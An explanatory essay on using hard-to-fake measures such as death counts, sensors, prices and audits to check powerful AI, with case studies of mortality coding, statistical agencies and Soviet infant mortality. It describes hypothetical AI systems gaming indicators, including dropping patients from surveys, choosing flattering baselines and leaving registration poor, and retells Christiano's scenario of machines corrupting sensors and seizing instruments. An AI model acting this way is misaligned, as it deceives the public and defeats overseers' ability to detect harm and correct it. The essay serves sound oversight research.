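# Hard outcome indicators as a check on powerful AI: deaths, sensors, prices and independent audits

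## Why people's approval may not be enough to correct an AI

Hard outcome indicators are measurements that are difficult to falsify, such as counts of deaths, readings from physical sensors, market prices and the findings of independent auditors. In AI safety, they are a possible check on systems that have become very good at pleasing people. Developers train and adjust AI systems largely on human judgements of their output, and customers, regulators and voters judge the systems later. These judgements can correct a system only if people notice and care when it serves them badly. A powerful enough AI could undermine this by influencing what people notice and care about.

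### The correction loop

People usually keep a system under control through a feedback loop. The system acts, people see some of the results, and those who dislike them complain, sue, take their money elsewhere or vote. Someone with the power to change, restrain or replace the system then does so. A correction signal is information that can trigger this last step. For example, if a bus company drops a busy route, passengers will complain within days, and if the company ignores them, the council can hire another one.

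Suppose a regional government hands its public services to an AI and tells it to maximise welfare, measured as the average answer to a survey question asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. The AI is an optimiser, which is any agent, human or artificial, that searches for actions that raise a score or further a goal. It also summarises the local news, sorts complaints and answers residents' questions before elections. This is AI curation, in which an AI selects, codes, summarises or explains information before people see it.

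Suppose 95% of residents answer 8 in a survey, while the other 5% answer 3 because the AI has closed the rural clinic they depend on. The average is 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 3 = 7.75. If the AI reopens the clinic and these patients start answering 8, the average rises to 8. It also rises to 8 if the survey stops reaching them. The same happens if they start answering 8 after reading week after week that clinics like theirs have closed everywhere and that they are lucky to have a bus to the city. An AI that searches widely and keeps whatever raises the score could choose either of these easier options without any ill will.

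A minority is especially exposed to this. Five per cent of voters cannot win an election alone, so they need other voters to hear about the clinic and to care. But those other voters never use it and know only what reaches them through the AI. A harm to most of the population would be harder to explain away, because people could check the official account against their own lives and their neighbours'.

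The example is artificial because one system does both jobs, but separating the jobs only partly solves the problem. If whoever operates the complaints desk rewards its AI for a low complaint count, the count will still fall, even if the two systems don't coordinate.

### Self-reports can mislead without any manipulation

In a 2002 BMJ article, "Health: perception versus observation", the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compared self-reported illness in two Indian states and the United States. Kerala, which had widespread schooling and good access to medical care, had the longest life expectancy in India and also the highest rates of self-reported illness. Bihar, much poorer and with few medical facilities, had shorter lives and very little reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. A ranking of the three by self-reported health would have put Bihar first.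 Sen argued that people who grow up surrounded by untreated disease see its symptoms as normal, while schooling and doctors teach people to recognise that something is wrong.

Bihar's rate of reported illness has stayed low. Mukherjee (2024) reports in *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar* that Bihar and Assam had the lowest rate in the 2017–18 national survey, at 25 per 1,000 people. Yet Bihar ranks only sixteenth for women's life expectancy, compared with eighth among the major states for men's.

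Part of Kerala's high rate of reported illness is probably real, since people who live to old age accumulate chronic illnesses. Sen's comparison doesn't show how much of the rate comes from illness and how much from readiness to report it. Comparing self-reports with objective measures for the same people can help separate the two. Onur and Velamuri (2018) did this for hypertension and lung disease in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, and found that self-reports substantially understated both.

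Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023) challenged Sen's explanation in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* They described the same imaginary health conditions to 2,311 adults in five Indian states and asked how much of a ten-year life each person would give up to have perfect health instead. Answers varied with age, religion, state of residence, existing illness and other factors, and the team concluded that social position does not account for inequalities in reported illness. This is weaker evidence against Sen than it seems, because the exercise measures how bad people think a described condition would be, whereas Sen was worried about people failing to recognise a condition they already have. The sample also did not include Kerala or Bihar.

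Self-reports are still useful. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, who found that in the great majority of studies people's ratings of their own health improved predictions of who would die. But self-reports become misleading when expectations differ between the groups or years being compared, as they would if an AI lowered people's expectations.

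A more recent example concerns people judging AI itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task, with roughly even odds.

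| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less |
| Estimate from the recorded times | 19% more |

The recorded times were also self-reports. Developers logged how long each task had taken, and the researchers could check many of the logs against screen recordings. The trial therefore compared the developers' general impression with a task-by-task record that had a random comparison group. The developers had some ability to judge their work, since their forecasts of how long a task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They were wrong about how the hours they spent using AI compared with the hours they would have spent without it, which nobody can observe. People who are asked whether an AI system has made their lives better have to make the same kind of comparison.

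The slowdown was measured with AI tools from February to June 2025, on large, mature codebases that the developers knew well, and it is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, but AI's effect had become harder to measure as developers came to rely on it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an unreliable signal. For the ten developers who returned, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The true gain was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI (METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour), and between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back tasks that they did not want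 to do by hand.

By November 2026, METR was comparing AI models with each other. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6.

The 2025 trial still provides a measured gap between what participants believed and what was recorded, but it is a single measurement on 16 people. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of the extra value produced were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may have been better calibrated or may have overcorrected, and only an experiment on the same people could show which.

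### Two costs

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge how things are going. Its reading is the value it reports, as distinct from the fact that the value is supposed to report. An optimiser who wants a better reading can get one in two ways. It can change the fact, at a cost *F*. Or it can tamper, which means changing the reading and leaving the fact alone, at a cost *T*. The second cost includes the risk of exposure, so roughly

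*T* = effort + (chance of discovery × loss if discovered).

An AI that is optimising only an indicator's reading will use whichever method takes less effort, changing the fact being measured or tampering with the reading. A hard outcome indicator is one whose reading is hard to move without changing the fact, and the useful way to judge this is to compare the effort of tampering with the effort of changing the fact. When tampering takes much more effort, even an AI optimising only the reading does better by improving the fact.

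Reopening the clinic in the example might cost two million a year, while dropping its patients from the survey would cost almost nothing, so average satisfaction is a soft indicator. If the government judged the AI by deaths in the villages around the clinic, the AI would have to deceive or win over doctors, families and registrars for years, which may well cost more than two million.

Hardness in this sense depends on who is tampering. The satisfaction survey is soft for the AI that runs it and fairly hard for one that only draws up bus timetables. An indicator can also become softer without anyone changing the instrument. Once an optimiser has made the easy improvements, further ones are more difficult, so *F* rises above *T* and cheating becomes the easier option. More capable AI should lower both *F* and *T*, and there is no general reason to expect *F* to fall faster.

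Some earlier studies of AI coding tools counted lines of code, which an AI can increase by writing the same function at greater length. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work on tasks where they could use AI, but those tasks took longer. Some of the extra code may have been useful. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, protected their own measure by fixing the list of tasks before deciding which ones allowed AI. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools write much more code but don't release proportionally more new software.

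### Measures that improve while things get worse

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes how a society could end in disaster by pursuing numbers that look good. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure: persuading someone versus helping them work out what is true, raising reported life satisfaction versus helping people live well, and reducing reported crime versus preventing crime. Trial and error works on the easily measured goals because the results are quick and clear. Institutions already lean towards these goals, and machine learning widens the gap between the two kinds of goal because it can try vastly more strategies.

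People respond by building proxies, which then stop tracking what they were meant to measure. In Christiano's example, a police force at first reduces complaints and makes citizens feel secure, but ends up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave them to trial and error as well, which also needs a measurable target. Many people really are getting richer in the meantime, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, questions whether this is likely enough to worry about, but calls none of its objections decisive.

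The obvious remedy is to use better measures, and *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) imagines a society that does so with some skill. Humans can no longer follow what automated factories and armies are doing, so they judge by results. Early on, some of the results they see are false. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and in a war game the defending drones let a city fall while corrupting its communications so that all looks well. People fix these problems by penalising frauds that come to light later, watching the city by satellite, auditing the auditors and backing up every camera with a hundred others. Nobody can explain what the drone treaties really do, but people can see that no one is dying.

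This works for a long time. Meanwhile, machines build the sensors, lay the communication lines and run the accountability systems, all so that no problem is ever reported. Some AI auditors find nothing. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always insist that there is a problem but can never show it in a way humans would understand. In the end, the machines seize or destroy the instruments and feed in perfect news, and the people are dead or powerless.

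Each extra camera raises *T* for a cheat who must tamper with cameras one at a time. But an optimiser that can take over the whole network only has to do so once to control every reading. A hundred cameras that the same machines built and connected may therefore be little better than one.

Christiano labels this scenario a story. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, and he places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He also thinks it would be much less frightening if change were slower. The story helps check whether a set of assumptions is consistent, and the most important of these is that people let AI systems build and maintain nearly all the instruments.

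Christiano mentions a variant in which the AI has some other goal and is only biding its time. Such a system could avoid correction without corrupting any sensors if people could no longer act on the readings. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he compared large-scale delegation to AI with hiring 100 billion employees, who could eventually stop anyone from reversing the changes they had made.

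### The case for hard indicators, and the main doubts

Even in Christiano's bleak story, good measures expose one fraud after another for years, and a society could use that time to slow down or make its AI systems safer. People can use hard indicators without understanding how an AI reasons or trusting its account of itself. These indicators can also reveal harm to people who do not complain. A low rate of reported illness in Bihar is a poor guide to how long women there live, whereas a count of deaths does not depend on what people had learned to expect.

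However, the indicators that are hardest to fake tend to measure gross harms. Patients of the closed clinic might live just as long but in more pain, or with less say over their lives, and the death count would not change. An AI could even use a good mortality figure to discredit these patients, arguing that more people would have died if things were really so bad. A government that had learned to distrust complaints would be inclined to agree. An indicator also loses its value as evidence once someone's reward or reputation depends on it, which is known as the Goodhart effect. Some indicators change only after the damage is done.

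Much of the disagreement is about whether *T* can stay above *F* as AI systems grow more capable. That depends on who handles the information between the event and the published figure, and AI already handles some of it in official statistics.

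## How an event becomes a number, and where AI already takes part

Suppose a woman of 55 dies of breast cancer in one of the villages that lost their clinics. Her death can count against the AI that closed the clinic only if it is included in a published figure and someone acts on that figure. The collection chain is the series of steps from an event to a published number and a decision based on it. For a death, the steps are detection, certification, coding, aggregation, publication and interpretation. An optimiser can make the figure look better by corrupting just one step, as long as nobody compares that step's input with its output.

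### From the death to the certificate

Detection is hard to corrupt, at least in a rich country. A body has to be buried or cremated, and a funeral director will want papers before arranging either. Anyone hiding the woman's death would have to silence her family, her doctor and the funeral director, and even then her employer and bank would notice she was gone.

*Implementation of ICD-11 for mortality* (Anderson, 2023) describes the next steps in the United States. A physician, medical examiner or coroner certifies the cause of death using the medical history and sometimes an autopsy, toxicology tests or the scene of the death. The funeral director supplies the personal details. The state registrar receives both and sends the record to the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the federal agency that compiles the national figures.

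The doctor writes the medical part as a sequence. The immediate cause goes on the top line, and each line below it gives the condition that led to the one above. The last line is the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the sequence. For this woman, the four lines might read cardiorespiratory arrest, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), lung metastases, and breast cancer.

Someone who wanted fewer recorded breast cancer deaths could pressure the doctor to stop at the third line of the death certificate. The patient's scans, prescriptions and hospital notes would then contradict the certificate, but someone would have to compare them to notice the discrepancy, which is slow to do.

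### Turning words into codes

Statisticians cannot add up free text, so a coder translates it into standard codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The woman's four lines become R09.2, J90, C78.0 and C50.9. The coder then picks one code, here C50.9 for breast cancer, as the underlying cause.

The National Center for Health Statistics has done all of this coding for the United States since 2011, and since June 2022 it has used a program called MedCoder, which it describes in *MedCoder*. A dictionary and language-processing software first deal with misspellings and variant terms. A machine learning model, trained on several years of already coded certificates, then converts the doctor's words into codes for the common causes. Finally, the program selects the underlying cause using ACME, an older set of decision tables whose fixed rules people can read.

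Anderson reports that by July 2023 the software was coding about 85% of records on its own, in less than a day. The other 15% needed some manual work and took one to two weeks.

According to the *MedCoder* entry in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) inventory of AI systems, the program flags complex or often miscoded causes of death for people to code. HHS classes the program as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, and describes the documentation available for internal review as limited. Both seem reasonable for software that doesn't decide anyone's treatment or benefits, but would be less so if governments started using deaths by cause as a main check on other AI systems.

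France went further because its rule-based program, Iris/Muse, could not code 38% of the death certificates from 2018 and 2019, and the national centre lacked the staff to code them by hand. Zambetta, Razakamanana and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks of the kind used for machine translation on about 5.3 million certificates to translate doctors' phrases into codes. In the final data, rules coded 62% of certificates, neural networks 34% and people 3%. (The woman's certificate above is adapted from an example in their methodological note.)

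The underlying cause matches what conventional coding would have given in an estimated 93.4% of cases. This overstates the networks' accuracy, because Iris/Muse codes more than half of the test certificates in either case, so those match automatically. Among the harder certificates, which people would otherwise have coded, the detailed code matched in 84.1% of cases, even with the help of the targeted manual coding, and the broad category of disease matched in 89.3%. Human coders also make mistakes, so a mismatch does not always mean that the network was wrong.

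The team chose some certificates for its few human coders by subject, such as AIDS or the death of a mother or infant, and others because the networks' confidence was low. An AI system was therefore helping to decide which of its own outputs people would check. Selecting certificates by low confidence is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it misses confident mistakes. It would also miss deliberate miscoding by a system that could set its own confidence scores. Having people code a random sample that the AI has no part in choosing guards against both. Zambetta and colleagues did use randomly drawn, hand-coded certificates from other years to measure accuracy.

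Miscoding also leaves better evidence than a false certificate, because the doctor's original words survive and anyone with access to them can code them again. NCHS sends its codes back to the states, which could compare them with their own records. But a change to a national coding program affects every certificate the program processes, many more than one dishonest doctor could falsify. Recoding a sample would expose the change only if the people or software doing it did not share the fault.

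Neither system shows any sign of tampering. Their developers trained them to reproduce past coding, and nobody rewards them for a low count. The situation would be different if an agency gave the work to a general-purpose model whose developer had a stake in the results. Understaffed agencies have a reason to hand more of this work to AI. *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, reports large staff cuts at US agencies that work on statistics, though the think tank is a strong critic of the administration that made them.

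Software codes workplace injuries as well as death certificates. For about a decade, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the US figures on jobs and consumer prices, has used machine learning to turn employers' descriptions of these injuries into codes for occupation and type of injury.

### Why the total is harder to shape

A count of all deaths doesn't depend on how each cause of death is coded. Moving the woman's death from breast cancer to another cause changes the counts for both causes but not the total. In the French data, around 15,000 certificates a year were missing, so Zambetta and colleagues entered those deaths in the final data under a code for unknown causes. The total therefore included these deaths, but the counts for particular diseases did not.

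Counts of deaths by cause can jump even when nobody makes a mistake. In 1999 the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the ICD. To measure the effect, statisticians coded a large sample of 1996 death certificates under both revisions. The 2001 report that Anderson reproduces found substantial breaks in the trends for septicaemia, influenza and pneumonia, Alzheimer's disease and kidney disease, caused purely by the new rules. Researchers could allow for the breaks because the agency had published them.

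Anderson expected the move to the eleventh revision no earlier than January 2028, after another round of double coding. Someone could use a change of classification to hide a real rise in one disease, but double coding makes this much harder.

However, the total contains less information. A few extra cancer deaths around a closed clinic may be noticeable in a table of cancer deaths but not in a count of deaths from all causes.

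### Adding up and dividing

Aggregation looks like plain arithmetic, but most comparisons use rates, and a rate needs a population. If 1,000 people die in a region of 100,000, the death rate is 1,000 per 100,000. If the official population estimate is 5% too high, the same deaths give

1,000 ÷ 105,000 × 100,000 ≈ 952.

If the population estimate is 5% too high, the death rate appears almost 5% lower than it is, even when every death certificate is accurate. In the United States the population figures come from the Census Bureau, which is in a different department from NCHS. This separation helps if someone corrupts the death records, but it also means that both sources need protection. A false population estimate should eventually conflict with school enrolments, tax records or the next census.

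A change of method can also change a reading. In June 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis announced that it would change how it calculates parts of its consumer price index, and economists expected this to lower recent inflation readings. Statisticians revise their methods all the time, often for good reasons, but a senator cited this change as a cause for suspicion in a letter to the Commerce Secretary about recent disputes over US statistics (Senate Banking Committee website, 2026). Outsiders can judge a revision if the agency explains it and publishes the old and new series side by side for a while, much as NCHS did with its two sets of codes.

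### Publication, where suppression costs least

About three million people die in the United States each year. Falsifying the total at its source would require changing many thousands of records in dozens of state offices, but a senior official could keep it from the public by blocking the publication of one table. Tampering is therefore much easier at publication, so *T*, as defined earlier, falls sharply at that stage.

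In *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers gives examples of how governments can withhold figures without inventing any. Venezuela stopped publishing inflation figures as its economic crisis deepened. During the pandemic, Brazil's government moved its daily release of COVID-19 figures until after the evening news, then removed cumulative cases and deaths from public view.

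A missing table is easy to notice if the agency has announced a release date, but it proves little by itself. In October 2025, for example, during a government shutdown, BLS cancelled a full monthly jobs report for the first time in its history.

Officials can also punish the people who publish the figures. On 1 August 2025 BLS reported that the US economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to ANI's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner*. Such revisions are routine, because the first estimates come out before all employers have replied. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer. Camino Gonzalez (2025) reports in *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* that the president said the figures were "rigged" to make him look bad, but gave no evidence.

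The July reading was already public when the commissioner was dismissed, so the danger was to later readings. The next commissioner would know that a weak report could lead to dismissal. A year later the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, as commissioner. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, thought the choice might ease concerns about trust.

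The second American dispute is about rules. The Commerce Department, which contains the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, adopted a scientific integrity policy in January 2025, just before Trump's second term. The policy barred anyone from suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. On 19 August 2026 the department replaced it without an announcement. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) first reported that this language was gone. Wolfers counted ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" and four of "political interference" in the old policy, and none of either in the new one. The only copy of the old policy Wolfers could find was in the Internet Archive, which the department did not control.

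The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) cites as its basis an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). In the order, Trump argued that public confidence in scientists had fallen and that the previous administration had politicised science. One of his examples was federal guidance on reopening schools that included edits by a teachers' union. The order required agencies to reconsider integrity policies issued between January 2021 and January 2025, including Commerce's previous one. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) that the aim was to stop people from manipulating science for political ends.

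These reasons explain why the department reopened its policy, but not why it removed a ban on political interference, since the ban seems to serve the same aim. The department did not respond to NPR, and in an October letter Senator Wyden's office (2026) asked what review had led to the change.

The new policy still bans fabrication and falsification, including leaving out data in a way that misrepresents the results, and it applies to political appointees. It leaves in place the federal laws on whistleblowers and on evidence in policymaking, and NPR notes that a separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies to be impartial. Given these protections, Wolfers may go too far in concluding that the government could now suppress a finished finding. But holding back an accurate report until after an election is not obviously falsification, and the old policy specifically ruled out delay.

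The department also now handles more of the enforcement internally. Its integrity officer, who answers to the deputy secretary, decides whether to investigate a complaint and chooses the five employees who investigate it. Complaints about people working directly for the secretary or deputy secretary go to the inspector general instead. In COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions* (2026), 20 organisations, including the American Statistical Association, asked the department to restore both the ban and the policy's explicit protection for whistleblowers.

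In a follow-up, *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn't* (2026), Wolfers says there is "absolutely no evidence" that the current numbers are fake and expects career staff to keep doing honest work. Wolfers makes one exception, a report on the 2020 election that the Census Bureau published the day before the rules changed. The report claimed that 24,000 non-citizens had voted, but it named no authors and didn't describe its methods. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, told NPR that the bureau's career experts had no part in it. Control over publication can therefore also be used to put a trusted agency's name on a figure that never went through its usual checks.

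The new Commerce policy covers the population estimates used to calculate every US death rate. It does not cover death counts or the jobs figures, because those come from the health department's NCHS and the Labor Department's BLS.

These disputes are among people. An AI system could not dismiss a commissioner, but one that drafts an agency's policies, schedules its releases or advises on appointments could delay an unwelcome table or make it less prominent without falsifying anything. People who interfere usually need others to cooperate, and some of those others talk to reporters. As an agency automates more of this work, fewer people are in a position to witness interference.

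### Interpretation

Even an accurate, public table has to reach people who can act on it. Wolfers points to the president's claim that drug prices had fallen by 600%, which was easy to refute because it was public. Such a fall is impossible, since a price that falls by 100% is already zero.

An AI assistant that explains statistics to one person at a time is harder to check. Suppose a resident asks the regional AI whether more people have died since the clinic closed. It could answer truthfully that deaths across the region are down, without mentioning the villages. Her neighbour might get a different answer, and neither would see the other's. Anyone could still use the published table to refute a false answer, but few people look up tables. Investigators could look for a pattern in the AI's answers if someone outside its control kept logs of them, or if they asked it the same questions themselves.

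Other hard indicators take different routes from the event to the decision.

| Step | Count of all deaths | Physical sensor | Market price | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes: someone finds or reports the death | Yes: the instrument responds to a physical change | Yes: a buyer and a seller agree a trade | Yes: the auditor chooses what to examine |
| First record | Yes: death certificate | Yes: logged value | Yes: record of the trade | Yes: working papers |
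| Coding | No, unless the count is by cause | Usually not | Not for a single price, but yes for a price index | Yes: the auditor classifies the findings |
| Aggregation | Yes | Often, as an average over time or place | Not for a single price, but yes for an index | Yes: many findings become one opinion |
| Publication | Yes: a government agency | Only if the owner releases the data | Yes: usually the exchange, almost at once | Often, though the audited organisation may control the release |
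| Interpretation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

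## Mortality statistics

Deaths are hard to fake because they are definite events with several witnesses and legal consequences. People rarely disagree about whether a woman is dead, though they may disagree about whether she is ill or satisfied. Until someone registers her death, her husband can't claim a widower's pension or remarry, and her children can't inherit the house, so the family will press for registration even if the authorities would prefer a lower count. The bank, the pension fund and the land registry then update their own records for their own reasons.

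The recorded cause of death can be wrong. The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered patients for years and certified their deaths as natural, but those deaths were still counted in the national total.

Outsiders can sometimes use records kept for other purposes to estimate deaths that a government won't disclose. In 2023 two independent Russian news outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, used the national register of inheritance cases to estimate how many Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. They calculated how far the cases for men exceeded the number expected from the cases for women, and put the toll at about 47,000 by the end of that May. Many young men own nothing worth inheriting, so the estimate depended on a correction for missing cases. But a government could prevent such an estimate only by closing or falsifying a register that heirs and notaries need.

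### Excess deaths and the choice of baseline

A count of deaths is hard to interpret without a comparison, so analysts calculate excess mortality, which is the number of observed deaths minus the number expected. The expected number, or baseline, is how many people would have died without the event in question. Nobody can observe the baseline, and having to estimate it from earlier years is the main weakness of the method.

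Suppose a region recorded 1,040, 1,030, 1,020, 1,010 and 1,000 deaths in five successive years. Then an AI closes several clinics, and 1,010 people die the next year. An analyst who uses the five-year average expects 1,020 deaths and finds 10 fewer than expected. Another, who extends the downward trend, expects 990 and finds 20 more than expected. Both methods are defensible, so an AI reporting on its own closures could pick the more flattering one without falsifying anything.

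Analysts can remove most of this freedom by publishing the method before the results come in, but that doesn't help with a harm that persists. If the closures cause 20 deaths every year, a five-year average will eventually include those deaths, and the excess will disappear even though the deaths continue.

Real estimates of excess deaths also differ. CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%* reports that three studies of the United States in 2020 found 14%, 28% and 38% more excess deaths than reported COVID-19 deaths. All three studies found that the official count was too low, but the largest estimate of the gap was almost three times the smallest.

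Mathew Kiang of Stanford University and colleagues avoided the baseline problem in *Applying machine learning to identify unrecognized COVID-19 deaths*. Hospitals tested nearly all their patients for the virus, so death certificates from hospitals recorded COVID-19 fairly reliably. The team trained a model on those certificates and used it to predict which deaths elsewhere were due to COVID-19. For March 2020 to December 2021, the model estimated 995,787 deaths from the disease, compared with 840,251 on the certificates. The difference is 155,536 deaths, or 19% of the official count, and about 111,000 of them happened at home.

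The COVID-19 deaths missing from the official count were spread unevenly. CIDRAP reports that the estimate for Alabama was 67% above the official figure. COVID-19 was also more likely to be left off the death certificate when the person was Hispanic, had not finished high school or lived in a poor county. A count by cause can therefore be least accurate for the people whose complaints are least likely to be heard. The total for all causes already included all of these deaths.

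The estimate assumes that deaths at home followed the same patterns as deaths in hospital, which is hard to verify when nobody tested the people who died at home. It is close to the official estimate of just under a million excess deaths for the same period. In Boston University's *New Estimates of Uncounted COVID-19 Deaths*, co-author Elizabeth Wrigley-Field argued that this match suggests the virus, not the measures against it, was the main cause of the harm. That is plausible but not certain, because excess mortality is a net figure. Restrictions may have prevented some deaths, such as those from influenza, and caused others by delaying medical care, and the two effects could roughly cancel out.

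*The Role of COVID-19 in Excess Mortality in Slovakia* used healthcare billing records, a source separate from death certificates, to identify people who had been in contact with the infection before they died. It found 35,399 such deaths in 2020–2022, compared with 21,395 confirmed COVID-19 deaths. The larger number probably includes some people who died with the virus but not of it, since it also exceeds the total of 31,789 excess deaths. The records also cast doubt on some of the official COVID-19 deaths, because 4,013 of the people counted had no documented contact with the infection.

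### Infant deaths in the Soviet Union

For decades, mortality figures made the Soviet Union look good. Nicholas Eberstadt noted in The New York Review of Books that life expectancy had risen from perhaps 30 years in 1897 to 68.7 by the late 1950s, and that by 1960 infant mortality was lower than in Italy or Austria. But the state's own figures then showed infant mortality rising by more than a third between 1970 and 1975.

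In the mid-1970s the Soviet statistical office stopped publishing infant mortality, life expectancy and death rates by age. It also withheld the age distribution from the 1979 census. In *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency wrote that this probably showed embarrassment.

In 1976 the French historian Emmanuel Todd published *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall"), which predicted the breakdown of the Soviet system and gave rising infant mortality as one of the signs. He drew on public figures that contradicted Western economic estimates, which still had Soviet output per head growing by about 2% a year. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. A single correct forecast is weak evidence for any one indicator, especially as Todd used several, and a state can survive for a long time with high infant mortality.

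Christopher Davis and Murray Feshbach made a fuller reconstruction in *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR in the 1970s* (1980), which the US Commerce Department published. They pieced together rates for 1975 and 1976 from scattered Soviet reports and adjusted them to Western definitions. They found that more births in the Central Asian republics, younger mothers and changes in birth order each explained little of the rise. The remaining possible causes included heavier drinking among mothers, poor medical care, influenza and contaminated infant formula.

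The Soviet Union resumed publishing infant mortality figures in October 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported them as 24.7 deaths per 1,000 live births in 1970, 27.3 in 1980 and 26 in 1985. These figures confirmed that the rate had risen, though they omit the mid-1970s peak. Feshbach had estimated that the rate could be as high as 40 by about 1980. The official figure for that year is about 34 even after it is raised by 22–25% to match the international definition. If the later official figures were right, outsiders correctly concluded that the rate had risen but may have overestimated its level.

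Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver (1986), in *Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union*, argued that the evidence for any real increase in infant mortality after 1971 was weak, because better registration could have raised the reported rate. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 babies in a rural district die, and clerks record all the births but only 70% of the deaths. The reported rate is 21. If the clerks start recording 90% of the deaths, the reported rate rises by 29% to 27, although the true rate is still 30.

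Infant deaths are particularly open to this problem because it is less clear what counts as one than it is for adult deaths. Soviet rules excluded babies born before 28 weeks, weighing under 1,000 grams and shorter than 35 centimetres if they died within seven days. Small changes in how doctors and clerks applied such rules could change the rate, and families had no pension or inheritance to claim that would give them a reason to insist on registration.

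Some of the evidence supports Anderson and Silver. *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989) reports that the infant mortality rate rose by 55.5% in rural areas between 1972 and 1976 but by 23.6% in urban ones, and registration was probably worse in the countryside. The CIA memo evaluates an article by a writer using the pseudonym Maksudov, who calculated the unpublished rates for Central Asia and the Caucasus. By his calculations, the rates fell by more than 20% in 1960, stayed flat for 12 years and then rose by 50% in four. Maksudov thought it more likely that officials had missed about 30% of infant deaths there in the earlier years. Assuming that the true trend in these regions matched that in Russia and Ukraine, he estimated that the real national rise in the 1970s was 10–15%.

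Brainerd (2008), in *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union*, tested the registration argument using archives opened after the Soviet collapse. Between 1971 and 1975 the rate rose by 14% in Moscow, where nearly every birth and death had been recorded for decades, so better recording should not have raised it there. It rose by nearly 60% in Khabarovsk, in the Far East, and fell in some other regions.

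Part of the rise was therefore probably real, perhaps a third of it if Maksudov was right. Even a small increase was very unusual for an industrialised country when infant mortality was falling almost everywhere else. The deaths of adult men are better evidence of decline, since few can have gone unregistered in a state that kept track of its workers. The CIA memo estimates that men's life expectancy fell from 66 years in 1965 to 62 in 1980.

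Brainerd found that the handwritten regional counts almost always added up to the republic's total and matched the published figures. Regional offices may have missed deaths, and officials withheld figures, but there was no sign that anyone had systematically falsified the numbers as they were reported upward.

A government that improves its registration of births and deaths can report higher infant mortality even if no more infants die. An AI that runs a health service and is rewarded for low infant mortality therefore has a reason to leave poor registration as it is. Auditors could look for this by comparing birth records with vaccination lists and school enrolments a few years later.

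### Hospital mortality ratios

Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths, so a raw count would punish them for it. English hospitals have tried to allow for this with the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR), which Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, define as

HSMR = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100.

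A hospital mortality ratio of 100 means that as many patients died as the national average would predict. A statistical model calculates the expected number of deaths by estimating each patient's risk from age, diagnosis, other illnesses and similar facts, then adding up the risks. The observed deaths are about as hard to fake as any other deaths, but the expected number depends on what the hospital records about its patients.

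Palliative care has been the most disputed of these entries. Patients who come into hospital to die would otherwise make a good hospital look bad, so the model gave a higher expected risk of death to anyone with the palliative care code, Z51.5. Telstra's *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022) found that among patients with blood infections, those with a palliative flag were four times as likely to die as those without one.

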